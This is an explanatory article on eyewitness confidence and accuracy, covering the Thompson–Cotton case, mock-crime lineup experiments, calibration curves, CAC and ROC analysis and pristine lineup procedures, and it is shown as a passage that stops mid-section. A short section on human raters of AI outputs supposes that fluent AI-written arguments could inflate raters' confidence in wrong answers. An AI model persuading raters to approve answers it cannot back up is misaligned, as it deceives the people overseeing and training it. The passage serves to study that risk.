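# Confidence and accuracy in eyewitnesses and in people who rate AI outputs: the confidence–accuracy characteristic plot

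## Why compare a person rating AI answers with an eyewitness?

A confidence–accuracy characteristic (CAC) plot shows how often eyewitnesses are right at each level of confidence they state. Psychologists draw it from lineup experiments to find out how much to trust a witness who says "I'm certain". People who rate the answers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also say how sure they are. Like a jury, anyone who uses their ratings has to decide how far to rely on another person's judgement.

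The problem was recognized earlier in eyewitnesses. Hugo Münsterberg, a Harvard psychologist, warned about unreliable witnesses in 1908. The psychologists Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, cite 349 wrongful convictions that DNA tests had overturned since 1989. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to over 70 percent of them, more than any other cause, and most of those witnesses believed what they said.

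### The lineup

In a lineup, police show a witness several people or photographs and ask whether the culprit is among them. One is the suspect, the person who police think may have committed the crime. The others are fillers, people who resemble the suspect but who police know are innocent. A typical photo lineup has at least five fillers, and the witness sees the photos all at once or one at a time. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler, or reject the lineup by saying the culprit is not there.

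Fillers guard against guessing. A witness who remembers nothing and picks at random from six photographs will choose the suspect one time in six. The other five times, the witness chooses a filler and the police know it is a mistake. If everyone in the lineup is a suspect, that protection disappears. Wixted and Wells compare such a lineup to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer. Witnesses pick fillers in 20 to 25 percent of the 75,000 lineups that police hold each year, according to The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015).

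A filler pick is a known error. A suspect pick is harder to interpret, because the suspect may be guilty or may be an innocent person who looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup. The witness's confidence might help tell these cases apart. If one witness says "that's him, no doubt about it" and another says "maybe number three", they have made the same choice, but few people would treat the two statements as equally good evidence.

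### Jennifer Thompson and Ronald Cotton

In the early hours of 29 July 1984, a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. She studied his face during the attack so that she could identify him later. She then helped police make a composite, a portrait assembled from separate features. According to The American Prospect, a restaurant manager saw the composite and named an employee, Ronald Cotton.

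A few days after the attack, detectives showed Thompson six photographs and told her that the rapist might not be among them. The warning was good practice, but the lineup was flawed because, as Wixted and Wells point out, all six men were suspects, so any choice she made would have accused one of them. By their account, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The American Prospect reports that the whole session lasted five minutes.

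The photograph was Cotton's. One detective asked Thompson whether she *thought* that was the guy, and she answered that it was him. Another asked if she was sure. "Positive," she said. About a minute later she asked whether she had done OK, and a detective told her she had done great. In *Jennifer Thompson*, an interview with the television documentary series Frontline, she says the police also told her, "We thought this might be the one."

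Thompson moved from "I think" to "positive" after only two questions and before anyone praised her, which complicates the usual account of her case as a story about praise. In *Dennis v. Secretary, Pennsylvania Department of Corrections*, an appeal in a murder case, Chief Judge McKee noticed the same thing in a Philadelphia detective's questioning. A witness had said that one photograph "looks like the one" who ran with the gun. The detective asked whether he could be sure, and the witness said he could. Neither exchange proves that the question caused the change, since a witness may also grow surer by looking longer, but asking for certainty is a poor way to find out how certain someone is.

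Thompson then viewed a live lineup of seven men. Accounts date it from three days to about a month after the attack. Cotton was the only man whose photograph she had already seen. She wavered between number four and number five, then chose number five, Cotton. (*Ronald Cotton*, a case history by the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, places this hesitation at the photo lineup instead.) In the hallway a detective, Mike Gauldin, told her that police had thought he might be the guy and that she had picked the same person from the photographs. She told Frontline that she felt "a huge amount of relief".

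At the trial in January 1985, Thompson testified that she was "absolutely sure". The jury convicted Cotton, and the court sentenced him to life plus 50 years. The Supreme Court of North Carolina ordered a new trial because the jury had not heard that the victim of a second rape that night had picked a filler. At the retrial in 1987, with the jury out of the room, the defence brought in Bobby Poole, a prisoner who, according to a fellow inmate, had admitted to both rapes. Thompson said she had never seen him in her life. The second jury convicted Cotton of both crimes.

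DNA testing cleared Cotton in 1995. According to a case summary that Frontline took from a National Institute of Justice report, one victim's samples had deteriorated too far to be conclusive. The other victim's samples did not match Cotton but did match Poole, who was in the state's database of convicted felons. Poole confessed to both rapes, and Cotton left prison on 30 June that year after ten and a half years.

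Five years later, in a New York Times opinion piece titled *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong*, Thompson (2000) wrote that she had been "completely confident" on the day she chose the photograph. She was arguing against an execution that rested on one witness's certainty, so she had good reason to stress how sure a mistaken witness can be. Even so, her memory does not match the hesitation and the "I think" of her first identification. Wixted and Wells conclude that feedback had changed her memory of how sure she had been, as it does for witnesses in experiments. If they are right, asking a witness years later how confident she was at the start cannot replace a record made at the time.

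Thompson grew more confident between the photographs and the trial, although she learned nothing new about the face she had seen in July 1984. In that time she learned that the police agreed with her, and she saw Cotton again, which made his face more familiar. The jury relied on her confidence at the trial. The case raises the general question of whether confidence is as good a sign of accuracy after someone has been told they are right as it was before.

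Feedback can make a witness's confidence less informative, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 witnesses each identify a suspect. Forty are sure, and 36 of them (90 percent) are right. Sixty are unsure, and 36 of them (60 percent) are right. An officer then tells all 100 that they chose well, and they all become sure. Their choices haven't changed, so 72 of the 100 are still right. But being sure now corresponds to a 72 percent chance of being right, and a jury can no longer use confidence to tell the stronger identifications from the weaker ones.

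American courts have not always treated a witness's confidence at the lineup separately from confidence at trial. In 1977 the US Supreme Court urged lower courts to consider how confident a witness had been at the time of the identification. But in 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty, and it did not distinguish between the two. Wixted and Wells think this excludes the useful statement, made at the lineup, along with the misleading one made at trial. In their view, the legal system made the key mistake when it ignored the warning in Thompson's hesitant first words.

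### The mock-crime experiment

Cotton's case resembles many others. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examined 161 cases in which an eyewitness misidentified someone whom DNA evidence later cleared. The Marshall Project reports that in more than half of them, the witness was unsure at the first identification but confident in court.

That is good evidence that witnesses' confidence grows as a case approaches trial. It is much weaker evidence that hesitant witnesses tend to be wrong, because the collection includes only mistaken identifications and so leaves out hesitant witnesses who were right. Carol DaRonch, for example, was unsure when she identified the serial killer Ted Bundy in 1975, but he was the man who had tried to kidnap her. To see how accuracy varies with confidence, researchers need both correct and mistaken identifications, and they need to know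 which are which.

In real investigations, psychologists seldom know whether a witness has identified the right person, so they stage crimes. Volunteers watch a live performance or a video in which somebody snatches a purse or robs a person at a cash machine. Later, some volunteers see a target-present lineup, which contains the culprit and usually five or seven fillers. Others see a target-absent lineup, in which an innocent person takes the culprit's place. Each volunteer picks someone or rejects the lineup, then states how confident they are. Because the experimenters know who the culprit is, they can score every answer. Picking the culprit or rejecting a lineup that does not contain the culprit is correct, and any other answer is an error.

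The target-absent lineup represents Cotton's situation, where police have the wrong man. The American Prospect describes an early experiment by Gary Wells that shows why researchers need it. Of 100 witnesses who saw a lineup with the culprit in it, 54 picked him and 21 said that he was not there. Wells then showed another 100 witnesses the same staged crime and a lineup without the culprit. Only 32 of them rejected it, 11 more than before, even though about 54 would have recognised the culprit if he had been there. Nearly all the rest chose the innocent person who looked most like him. Wells's explanation was that witnesses often compare the faces with one another and pick the closest match, when they should compare each face with their memory.

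Researchers also have to decide who counts as the innocent suspect. In some studies they name one person in the target-absent lineup in advance. In others they name nobody and divide the total number of picks from that lineup by the number of people in it. If 30 witnesses choose somebody from a six-person lineup without the culprit, researchers using this method count five mistaken identifications of an innocent suspect. The division assumes that the lineup is fair, with no one standing out. In Wells's experiment, where the picks were concentrated on a single lookalike, it would have underestimated that person's risk of being mistakenly identified.

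Police and prosecutors objected early on that laboratory experiments mean nothing for real victims and detectives. A volunteer watching a purse-snatching on video has certainly not been through what Thompson went through. But the experiments provide many judgements, each with a confidence rating and a known right answer, which case files almost never can.

### What an AI rater does

An AI rater is a person who judges whether an AI system's output is correct or good. The output might be an answer to a medical question, a summary of a contract or some code. The rater marks it right or wrong, gives it a score, or says which of two outputs is better.

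Developers use such ratings to train AI systems. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a system to produce more of the kind of output that raters preferred. They also use ratings to test a finished system, scoring it by the share of its answers that raters approve. Some organisations also have a person check an AI system's work before anyone acts on it, as a form of oversight.

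In each of these uses, a rater's mistake affects more than the one answer. If raters approve wrong answers that read well, training will push the system towards producing more of them, and a test that relies on the same raters will not reveal the problem. The people who use the ratings cannot recheck everything, since they hired raters because they had no cheaper way to find out what was right. But they can ask raters to state their confidence in each rating. They could then accept the confident ratings and send the doubtful ones to a second rater or a specialist. This saves effort only if confident ratings are correct more often than doubtful ones.

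The relationship between confidence and accuracy also has to hold under the conditions in which people rate answers, and raters do not always see an answer on its own. It may come with the AI system's explanation of why it is correct, or with a second system's argument for it. An unsure rater may then read a fluent, well-organised case for the answer before giving a verdict.

An AI-written argument of this kind may raise a rater's confidence as police feedback raises a witness's. If it does so equally for right and wrong answers, without helping raters tell them apart, then raters who say they are "sure" will be right less often after the argument than before it, as with the 100 witnesses. This is a hypothesis, and its resemblance to the Cotton case is not evidence for it. Thompson learned nothing about who had attacked her from hearing "You did great", but an argument may contain a fact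 or a calculation that the rater can check, in which case the added confidence may be deserved. To test this, researchers would need answers they already know to be right or wrong, and each rater's stated confidence before and after reading the argument.

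## How is a confidence–accuracy characteristic plot made, and what does it show?

In a mock-crime experiment, researchers record whom each volunteer chose, how confident they were, and whether they were right. They then summarize hundreds of these answers in a number or a graph to see how confidence relates to accuracy. Psychologists first used a correlation coefficient, then the calibration curve, and more recently the confidence–accuracy characteristic (CAC) plot. Confidence can look nearly worthless on one measure and highly informative on another, even when both are calculated from the same answers.

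### The correlation coefficient

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is 0 when they have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. For eyewitnesses, researchers score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong, then correlate these scores with the confidence ratings. Statisticians call the result a point-biserial correlation because the accuracy score takes only two values.

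Early studies, several of them from 1978, generally found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to .20, which suggested that the two had little to do with each other. These studies pooled all witnesses, including those who rejected the lineup. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler combined the results of 30 experiments and found a correlation of .41 among choosers, the witnesses who picked someone. Wixted and Wells think it was sensible to look at choosers separately, since only a witness who has picked someone goes on to accuse that person in court.

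By the usual conventions of psychology, a correlation of .41 is between medium (.30) and large (.50). Yet many psychologists kept citing the 1995 analysis as evidence of a weak relationship, and in a 2014 court brief the American Psychological Association described the correlation as "only 0.41". The Supreme Court of Georgia had already gone further in 2005, when it cited a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" between certainty and accuracy as the basis for its advice on jury instructions.

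Juslin, Olsson and Winman objected in 1996 that the correlation coefficient between confidence and accuracy can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Witnesses are perfectly calibrated if those who say they are 60 percent sure are right 60 percent of the time, those who say 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time, and so on.

Suppose 100 witnesses are perfectly calibrated. Fifty say they are 60 percent sure, and 30 of them are right. The other 50 say they are 80 percent sure, and 40 of them are right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is only .22. Suppose another 100 witnesses are also perfectly calibrated, but 50 say they are 10 percent sure and 50 say 90 percent. The correlation rises to .80. Both groups are equally well calibrated, but confidence varies more in the second. The correlation coefficient partly measures that spread, which depends on who took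 part in the experiment and how well they saw the culprit.

The thesis *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices* included a meta-analysis in which the point-biserial correlation and calibration were only weakly related.

The correlation coefficient also suits a researcher who knows which witnesses were right and wants to know how much more confident they were, on average, than those who were wrong. A juror instead has to judge from a witness's confidence whether the witness was right. Wixted and Wells illustrate the difference with invented data for 30 witnesses who picked someone from a lineup. The correlation is .36, but 80 percent of the witnesses who gave the top confidence rating were right, compared with 33 percent of those who gave the lowest.

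### The calibration curve

Juslin and his colleagues recommended plotting accuracy directly against confidence. On a calibration curve, the horizontal axis shows stated confidence from 0 to 100 percent and the vertical axis shows the percentage of choices that were correct. Perfectly calibrated witnesses would produce a diagonal line. In its fullest form, the calculation at each level of confidence is:

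correct choices of the culprit ÷ all choices, whether of the culprit or of a filler

An experiment published by Brewer and Wells in 2006 shows how much the change of measure can matter. Volunteers watched a video of a mock crime and then tried to identify a thief and a waiter from it. Half of the lineups contained the person they were looking for. Wixted and Wells report that choosers who were 0 to 20 percent confident were right 26.6 percent of the time, and those who were 90 to 100 percent confident were right 84.9 percent. The correlations between confidence and accuracy were only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter. A judge who saw just the correlations might well have told a jury to ignore confidence, although the most confident choosers were right about three times as often as the least confident.

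This applies to choosers, the witnesses who picked someone from the lineup. Among witnesses who rejected the lineup, confidence predicted accuracy much less well, both in this experiment and in the 1995 analysis.

Some psychologists still saw the curve as a reason for pessimism, because witnesses who said they were at least 90 percent sure were right less than 90 percent of the time. It is fair to call these witnesses overconfident, since picking a filler is a mistake and they should have allowed for that possibility when stating their confidence. Calibration curves can also show more serious overconfidence, as Olsson and Juslin (2002), in *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses*, found when people tried to identify voices.

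But police do not prosecute fillers, so a calibration curve includes many errors that could never mislead a court about a defendant.

### Counting only suspects

Mickes (2015), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, gave the CAC plot its name. It differs from a calibration curve in leaving out the fillers. At each level of confidence, researchers calculate suspect-identification accuracy:

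guilty suspects identified ÷ (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

Identifications of guilty suspects come from target-present lineups and those of innocent suspects from target-absent lineups. If the experimenters did not choose an innocent suspect in advance, then for each confidence level they estimate the number of innocent-suspect identifications by dividing the number of filler choices from target-absent lineups by the lineup size.

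A hypothetical experiment shows how much the two graphs can differ. Suppose that 500 witnesses see a six-person lineup with the culprit in it and another 500 see one without him. The second lineup has no designated suspect. Witnesses who pick someone say whether their confidence is high or low.

| Confidence | Correct choices | Target-absent filler choices | Estimated innocent-suspect choices | CAC plot | Calibration curve |
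|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 60 | 60 ÷ 6 = 10 | 180 ÷ 190 = 95% | 180 ÷ 240 = 75% |
| Low | 40 | 180 | 180 ÷ 6 = 30 | 40 ÷ 70 = 57% | 40 ÷ 220 = 18% |

The calibration figures here leave out filler choices from target-present lineups. Many published studies do the same, and Wixted and Wells say leaving them out usually makes little difference.

Both columns describe the same witnesses. Of the 60 highly confident mistakes in target-absent lineups, about 50 were identifications of people the police would have known to be innocent, and only about ten were of the suspect. The CAC figure of 95 percent therefore reflects both how good the witnesses' memories were and how well the lineup exposed their mistakes. Jurors need this figure because they see only the identifications of suspects.

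Researchers can also convert one figure into the other, which is useful when an old paper includes only a calibration curve. They turn the calibration percentage into odds and multiply by the size of the lineup. In the example, 75 percent means odds of 3 to 1, and multiplying by six gives 18 to 1, or 95 percent. The conversion can make a study's results look quite different. Low-confidence choices in the Brewer and Wells experiment were right only about a quarter of the time, but Mickes points out that when choices of fillers are excluded, the odds that a low-confidence identification was correct were about 3 to 1.

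All of this depends on the lineup being fair. If the innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did and drew 40 of the 60 high-confidence choices, high-confidence accuracy would be 180 out of 220, or 82 percent. A researcher who divided the 60 choices by six would still report 95 percent.

Even without an obvious lookalike, the person who replaces the culprit may resemble him more or less than the average filler does. Dividing by six will make witnesses look too accurate if the resemblance is stronger and not accurate enough if it is weaker, which is a reason to distrust the exact height of any single plot. Wixted and Wells expect these errors to even out over many studies if experimenters choose the replacement by the same rule as the fillers, such as matching the culprit's description. They also want researchers to publish how often witnesses picked each face, so that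 readers can check whether one person attracted most of the choices.

### Reading the two axes

Guessing can produce an accuracy of 50 percent on the vertical axis of a CAC plot, which may mislead readers who expect a score near zero. If 1,000 witnesses who remember nothing pick at random from six-person target-present lineups, about 167 will pick the guilty suspect. If another 1,000 pick at random from six-person target-absent lineups, about 167 will pick the innocent suspect. Accuracy is the share of identified suspects who are guilty, which here is half.

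Chance accuracy equals the base rate, the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty, because suspects picked at random are guilty as often as suspects in general. Half of the lineups in the invented experiment contained the culprit, so chance was 50 percent, and the low-confidence figure of 57 percent was only seven points better than guessing. On the calibration curve, the same witnesses scored 18 percent, where guessing would have given about 14. In one experiment that Wixted and Wells replotted, about two-thirds of the lineups contained the culprit, so chance was about 67 percent.

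The horizontal axis of a CAC plot can use any confidence scale whose levels have a clear order, because the plot shows how accuracy changes as confidence goes from low to high. Witnesses can rate themselves from 1 to 5 or just say "high" or "low". A calibration curve, by contrast, requires a scale from 0 to 100 percent, since it compares stated confidence with the percentage of witnesses who were right. Very few police departments ask for a percentage. In Houston, for example, robbery witnesses chose between "positive", "strong tentative" and "weak tentative", and these answers can go directly on the axis of a CAC plot.

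Researchers often merge neighbouring confidence levels when few witnesses used them, because a percentage based on a handful of choices is unreliable. In one of her experiments, Mickes combined all ratings from 0 to 60 into a single point. A low-confidence point on one study's plot may therefore include witnesses who would be classed as moderately confident in another study.

### How the base rate changes the answer

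A CAC plot from an experiment with equal numbers of target-present and target-absent lineups gives the probability that an identified suspect is guilty, but only where half of all suspects are guilty. That proportion may be quite different in police lineups. If detectives often suspect the wrong person, there are more innocent suspects for witnesses to pick by mistake and fewer guilty ones to pick correctly.

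Suppose that witnesses make a high-confidence identification of the suspect in 50 percent of lineups when the suspect is guilty, and in 3 percent when the suspect is innocent. In a city where 35 percent of suspects are guilty, 1,000 lineups include 350 guilty suspects and 650 innocent ones. Witnesses confidently identify 175 of the guilty and about 20 of the innocent, so 90 percent of these identifications are correct. In another city, the witnesses are equally good and mean the same thing by "sure", but only 10 percent of suspects are guilty. There, 1,000 lineups produce 50 confident identifications of guilty suspects and 27 of innocent ones, so 65 percent are correct.

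This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If b is the base rate, h is the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects at a given level of confidence, and f is the rate at which they identify innocent ones, the probability that an identified suspect is guilty is:

(b × h) ÷ [(b × h) + ((1 − b) × f)]

The calculation assumes that h and f stay the same when the base rate changes. The rates in the two-city example are invented, but the first result is realistic. Wixted and Wells applied the rule to Wetmore and colleagues' experiment with fair lineups and found that high-confidence identifications were about 90 percent accurate at a base rate of 35 percent.

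In the same data, confidence mattered most when the base rate of guilty suspects was low. If 80 percent of suspects were guilty, an identification would be 98.5 percent accurate at high confidence and 94 percent accurate at low confidence, so a juror would lose little by ignoring the difference. At a base rate of 30 percent, the figures would be 87.7 and 62.8 percent. Extending the calculation to a base rate of 10 percent puts low-confidence accuracy at about 30 percent, so most suspects identified with low confidence would be innocent.

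Police files can't be used to calculate the base rate, because they don't show who was guilty. Researchers estimated the 35 percent figure for Houston using a statistical model of memory, and Wixted and Wells accept that it could be wrong. Other research suggests that police sometimes put people in lineups with little evidence against them. In a national survey, more than a third of American crime investigators thought they needed no evidence of a person's guilt before doing so. Behrman and Richards examined 306 lineups in Northern California from which a witness had picked someone. In 40 percent of them, police had no earlier evidence against the suspect, and in another 30 percent they had minimal evidence.

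Police can raise the base rate, the share of suspects who are guilty, by waiting until they have independent evidence against a person before putting that person in a lineup. Identifications at every level of confidence will then be more trustworthy. Jurors should also bear the base rate in mind, because a 95 percent accuracy figure from a laboratory plot depends on that study's mix of guilty and innocent suspects and does not automatically apply to the defendant.

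### What an ROC curve adds

In 1978 Gary Wells divided the influences on eyewitness identification into system variables, which the justice system controls, such as the type of lineup, and estimator variables, which it does not, such as the lighting at the crime or how long the witness saw the culprit. Mickes argues that the two kinds usually call for different analyses. She recommends the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for a police chief deciding which procedure to adopt, and the CAC plot for a juror deciding whether to believe a particular witness.

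An ROC curve measures discriminability, which is how well people as a group can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, however willing they are to pick someone. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory* (2012), explain it with a medical test. Suppose a blood test gives scores from 0 to 100, and doctors diagnose a disease in anyone who scores above 50. They correctly diagnose 63 percent of people with the disease and wrongly diagnose 16 percent of people without it. Lowering the cutoff to 30 raises these figures to 80 and 40 percent, and raising it to 70 reduces them to 43 and 4 percent. Each cutoff gives one point on a graph, with false positives on the horizontal axis and true positives on the vertical, and the ROC curve runs through these points. A useless test produces a diagonal line, and a better test produces a curve closer to the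 top left corner.

For eyewitnesses, the cutoff is the level of confidence. Researchers first count only the most confident identifications, then add less confident ones step by step. In the invented experiment with 1,000 witnesses, the high-confidence choices give a correct identification rate of 180 out of 500, or 36 percent, and an estimated false identification rate of 10 out of 500, or 2 percent. Adding the low-confidence choices raises the rates to 44 and 8 percent. A CAC plot instead shows accuracy separately for each level, 95 percent for high confidence and 57 percent for low. The ROC curve does not depend on the base rate either, because researchers calculate its two rates separately for guilty and innocent suspects.

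Before they adopted ROC curves, psychologists often compared lineup procedures by dividing the correct identification rate by the false identification rate. In a review by Steblay, Dysart and Wells, these rates averaged 52 and 28 percent for lineups that showed all the faces at once, and 44 and 15 percent for lineups that showed them one at a time. The ratios are 1.9 and 2.9, so showing the faces one at a time seemed better. Mickes and colleagues reply that such a ratio confuses good discrimination with caution. The blood test's ratio, for example, rises from 2 at the lowest cutoff to about 4 at the middle one and nearly 11 at the highest, although the test itself doesn't change. When Mickes and colleagues compared the two types of lineup with ROC curves, showing all the faces at once did better.

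### A brief look at the culprit

An experiment by Palmer, Brewer, Weber and Nagesh, which Mickes reanalysed, shows how ROC and CAC can lead to different conclusions. A research assistant approached members of the public while a second assistant came into view for either 5 or 90 seconds. The participants later tried to pick the second assistant from an eight-person lineup. The ROC curve was higher for 90-second views than for 5-second views. The area under the relevant part of the curve was .128 for the longer views and .098 for the shorter ones, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .053).

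On the CAC plot, however, high-confidence identifications were about as accurate after 5 seconds as after 90. People who had seen the assistant briefly were less likely to be highly confident, but when they were, they were usually right. An expert witness who told a jury to distrust anyone who had only glimpsed the culprit would be overlooking this. Mickes concludes that if jurors know a witness was confident at the lineup, they would learn little more from how long the witness saw the culprit.

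### One photograph or six

In a showup, unlike a lineup, the police show a witness only one person and ask whether that person is the culprit. There are no fillers, so every mistaken choice is an identification of the suspect. The 60 errors in the six-person example were divided by six to get ten, but for a showup the divisor would be one.

Mickes tested 500 students online. They saw four faces for three seconds each, believing their task was to count them, then played Tetris for ten minutes. Some then saw a six-person lineup and others saw a showup. All had to say whether it included a face from the earlier set. The ROC curve was higher for the lineup, with a partial area of .065, compared with .037 for the showup.

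Police who can use either a showup or a lineup should choose the lineup, because it lets them pursue more of the guilty suspects and fewer of the innocent ones. If they acted only on showup identifications made with the highest confidence, they would pursue 49 percent of guilty suspects and 10 percent of innocent ones. With a lineup, they could act on every identification made with at least 70 percent confidence and pursue 57 percent of the guilty and 6 percent of the innocent.

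The lineup also does better on the CAC plot, so here jurors have reason to care which procedure the police used. Among students who were 100 percent confident, the lineup produced 30 correct identifications and four filler choices from target-absent lineups. Dividing the four by six to estimate false identifications of an innocent suspect gives an accuracy of about 98 percent. The showup produced 67 correct identifications and 12 false ones, an accuracy of 85 percent. The right face appeared in 42 percent of the lineups and 52 percent of the showups, but a lower base rate should have reduced the lineup's accuracy, so it cannot explain the lineup's advantage. The 98 percent is a rough figure because it rests on only four filler choices.

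Across the range of confidence, the showup came closer to perfect calibration than the lineup. Mickes does not count this in the showup's favour, because courts need accurate identifications more than they need a witness's stated percentage to match the percentage who are right. She suggests that people fail to appreciate how hard a showup is. An innocent suspect usually fits the culprit's description and may seem familiar for that reason alone, whereas witnesses who see six similar faces side by side can tell immediately that the task is difficult.

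### When CAC plots agree

Two procedures sometimes produce the same CAC plot but different ROC curves. Mickes imagines two types of lineup in which identifications made with at least 70 percent confidence are 90 percent accurate. Out of 1,000 witnesses, one type yields 300 such identifications and the other yields 150. These identifications are equally trustworthy from either type, so a juror in a single case has no reason to care which one the police used. But the first type gives a police department twice as much reliable evidence.

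Some policy choices can't be made by picking the procedure with the higher ROC curve. For instance, telling witnesses that the culprit may be absent probably makes them less willing to choose someone, but no better at telling guilty from innocent. If so, the results with and without the warning lie on the same ROC curve, and the warning reduces identifications of both innocent and guilty suspects. Mickes accepts that whether to give the warning then depends on the base rate and on how many missed culprits people will tolerate to avoid one false identification.

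## How accurate are confident identifications made under sound procedures?

When adults in mock-crime experiments picked a suspect and immediately said they were 90 to 100 percent sure, they were right about 97 percent of the time. Wixted and Wells calculated this figure from 15 experiments. They apply it only to lineups that meet five conditions, which they call pristine. The conditions come from a 1998 white paper that Wells and five other psychologists wrote for the American Psychology-Law Society.

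### The five pristine conditions

In 1990 Wells and Luus compared a police lineup to a scientific experiment. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit, and they use the witness's choice to test it. Wells and Luus argued that the precautions scientists take against bias should therefore work for lineups too.

A lineup should contain only one suspect, so that police can detect a wrong guess when the witness picks a filler. They could not do this with Jennifer Thompson's photo lineup. If police suspect several people of the same crime, they should put each suspect in a separate lineup with fillers chosen for that lineup.

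The suspect should not stand out in a lineup. If a witness described a thin man with a moustache and only the suspect has a moustache, a person who never saw the crime could pick him. Researchers test for this with mock witnesses, who know only the description. In a fair six-person lineup, mock witnesses choose the suspect about one time in six.

A lineup can be unfair to an innocent suspect even when the fillers match the witness's description. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. Police had come to suspect him through a composite sketch made with the victim's help, so it was no coincidence that he closely resembled the real attacker, a serial rapist. Wixted and Wells recommend that when a composite or a surveillance image leads police to a suspect, the fillers should resemble that image as well as match the description. Otherwise an innocent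 suspect may be the only person in the lineup who looks much like the culprit.

The police should warn the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. Witnesses tend to approach a lineup as a search for the culprit, and without the warning they may feel they have failed if they choose nobody. In every mistaken identification that DNA tests have exposed, choosing nobody was the right answer. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that the warning lost most of its effect if witnesses had already heard a suggestion that the culprit would be in the lineup. These witnesses made more mistaken identifications and were more confident in them. A detective who phones a witness to say "We got the guy" could have the same influence, and Wixted and Wells know of no workable way to prevent it.

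The officer who runs the lineup, called the administrator, should be blind, meaning unaware of which person is the suspect. In an experiment published in 2001, Garrioch and Brimacombe asked volunteers to run lineups from a script and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no expectation. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95 percent of the witnesses thought they had received none. So an honest officer who follows instructions can still make a mistaken witness more confident.

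Blind administrators also keep better records. When Rodriguez and Berry had volunteers run lineups, those who knew who the suspect was often failed to record that a witness had picked a filler, while those who did not know recorded every choice. If no blind officer is available, the investigator can put the photographs in shuffled folders or show them on a laptop that faces away, and so cannot tell which one the witness is looking at.

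Finally, the administrator should ask how confident the witness is immediately after the choice, before anyone can comment on it. Experts disagree about how to ask. In *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method on the Confidence-Accuracy Relationship*, Arndorfer and Charman (2022) note that the standard advice was once to record the witness's own words, whereas more recent advice favours a scale of words or numbers. Wixted and Wells found no police field study that compared the methods. They also want police to film the whole procedure, as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended in 2014, so that jurors can see any initial hesitation.

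The evidence is stronger for some of the five conditions than for others. Wixted and Wells showed in detail that biased lineups reduce the accuracy of highly confident witnesses. For the other conditions, they had good reasons to expect harm but no detailed measurements of high-confidence accuracy. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund used results from the same review to argue that confidence can be informative even when conditions are not pristine. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they think a jury may learn more from how confident a witness was than from whether the procedure was pristine. Wixted and Wells agree about low confidence, which they regard as a warning under any procedure.

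In 2001 no American jurisdiction used blind administrators. By 2017 eight states required them by law, including North Carolina, where Cotton was convicted. Many other places had not changed their procedures, and Wixted and Wells say their conclusions about high confidence do not yet apply there.

### Fifteen experiments on one scale

Wixted and Wells searched a database of scientific papers for work on calibration, confidence and eyewitness identification, then checked the papers that this work cited and the papers that cited it. They kept studies in which adults tried to recognise a face in a lineup and rated their confidence within five minutes of choosing. The experimenters also had to have chosen the innocent suspect who replaced the culprit by the same rule as the fillers, so that the suspect would not stand out by design. Twenty studies qualified, and 15 of them used a confidence scale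 from 0 to 100, so Wixted and Wells could average their results.

Most of the original authors had published only calibration curves, so Wixted and Wells used software to read the values off these graphs, then converted them to suspect-identification accuracy.

In the 15 experiments, suspect identifications made with 90 to 100 percent confidence were correct 97.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.7 percent for those made with 0 to 20 percent confidence.

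Low-confidence accuracy ranged from 37.5 to 83.3 percent across experiments. Guessing would have given about 50 percent, so the lowest figure probably reflects a small sample, since witnesses made fewer identifications with low confidence than with high confidence. High-confidence accuracy ranged only from 94.2 to 99.7 percent, so it is unlikely that one or two unusual experiments produced the high average.

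Still, the 15 experiments are not fully independent. The psychologist Neil Brewer is an author of nine of them, and one of those nine reused some of the volunteers from another. Most of the original papers did not report how often witnesses picked each face, so Wixted and Wells could not confirm that every lineup was fair.

Accuracy was lower in a separate experiment that Colloff, Wade and Strange published in 2016. Volunteers watched a video of a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. In the fair lineups, either every face had the feature or the experimenters had covered it up on every face. Only about 86 percent of high-confidence identifications from these lineups were correct. Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the difference and concluded that researchers do not fully understand what determines high-confidence accuracy. The 97 percent figure is an average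 from a particular group of experiments, and a fair lineup does not guarantee it.

Wixted and Wells also went back to the research that had made courts sceptical of confidence. They requested the original data from the 30 experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis. Most of the data no longer existed, but J. Don Read, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, still had the results of three experiments. In these, the correlations between choosers' confidence and accuracy were .25, .51 and .36. Their average, .37, is close to the .41 in the full analysis.

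On CAC plots, suspect identifications at the highest confidence level were 91 percent correct in one of these experiments and 100 percent correct in the other two, an average of 97 percent. At the lowest level, the average was 61 percent, raised slightly because one experiment used more lineups with the culprit than without. Three experiments out of 30 are a small sample, and the only evidence that they were typical is their correlations. But like the Brewer and Wells experiment, they show that the most confident witnesses can be very accurate even when the correlation is modest.

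### What police can infer without knowing who is guilty

Researchers have to study police lineups to find out whether real witnesses behave like volunteers. They rarely know whether the suspect is guilty, but they know the fillers are innocent, and this allows an indirect test.

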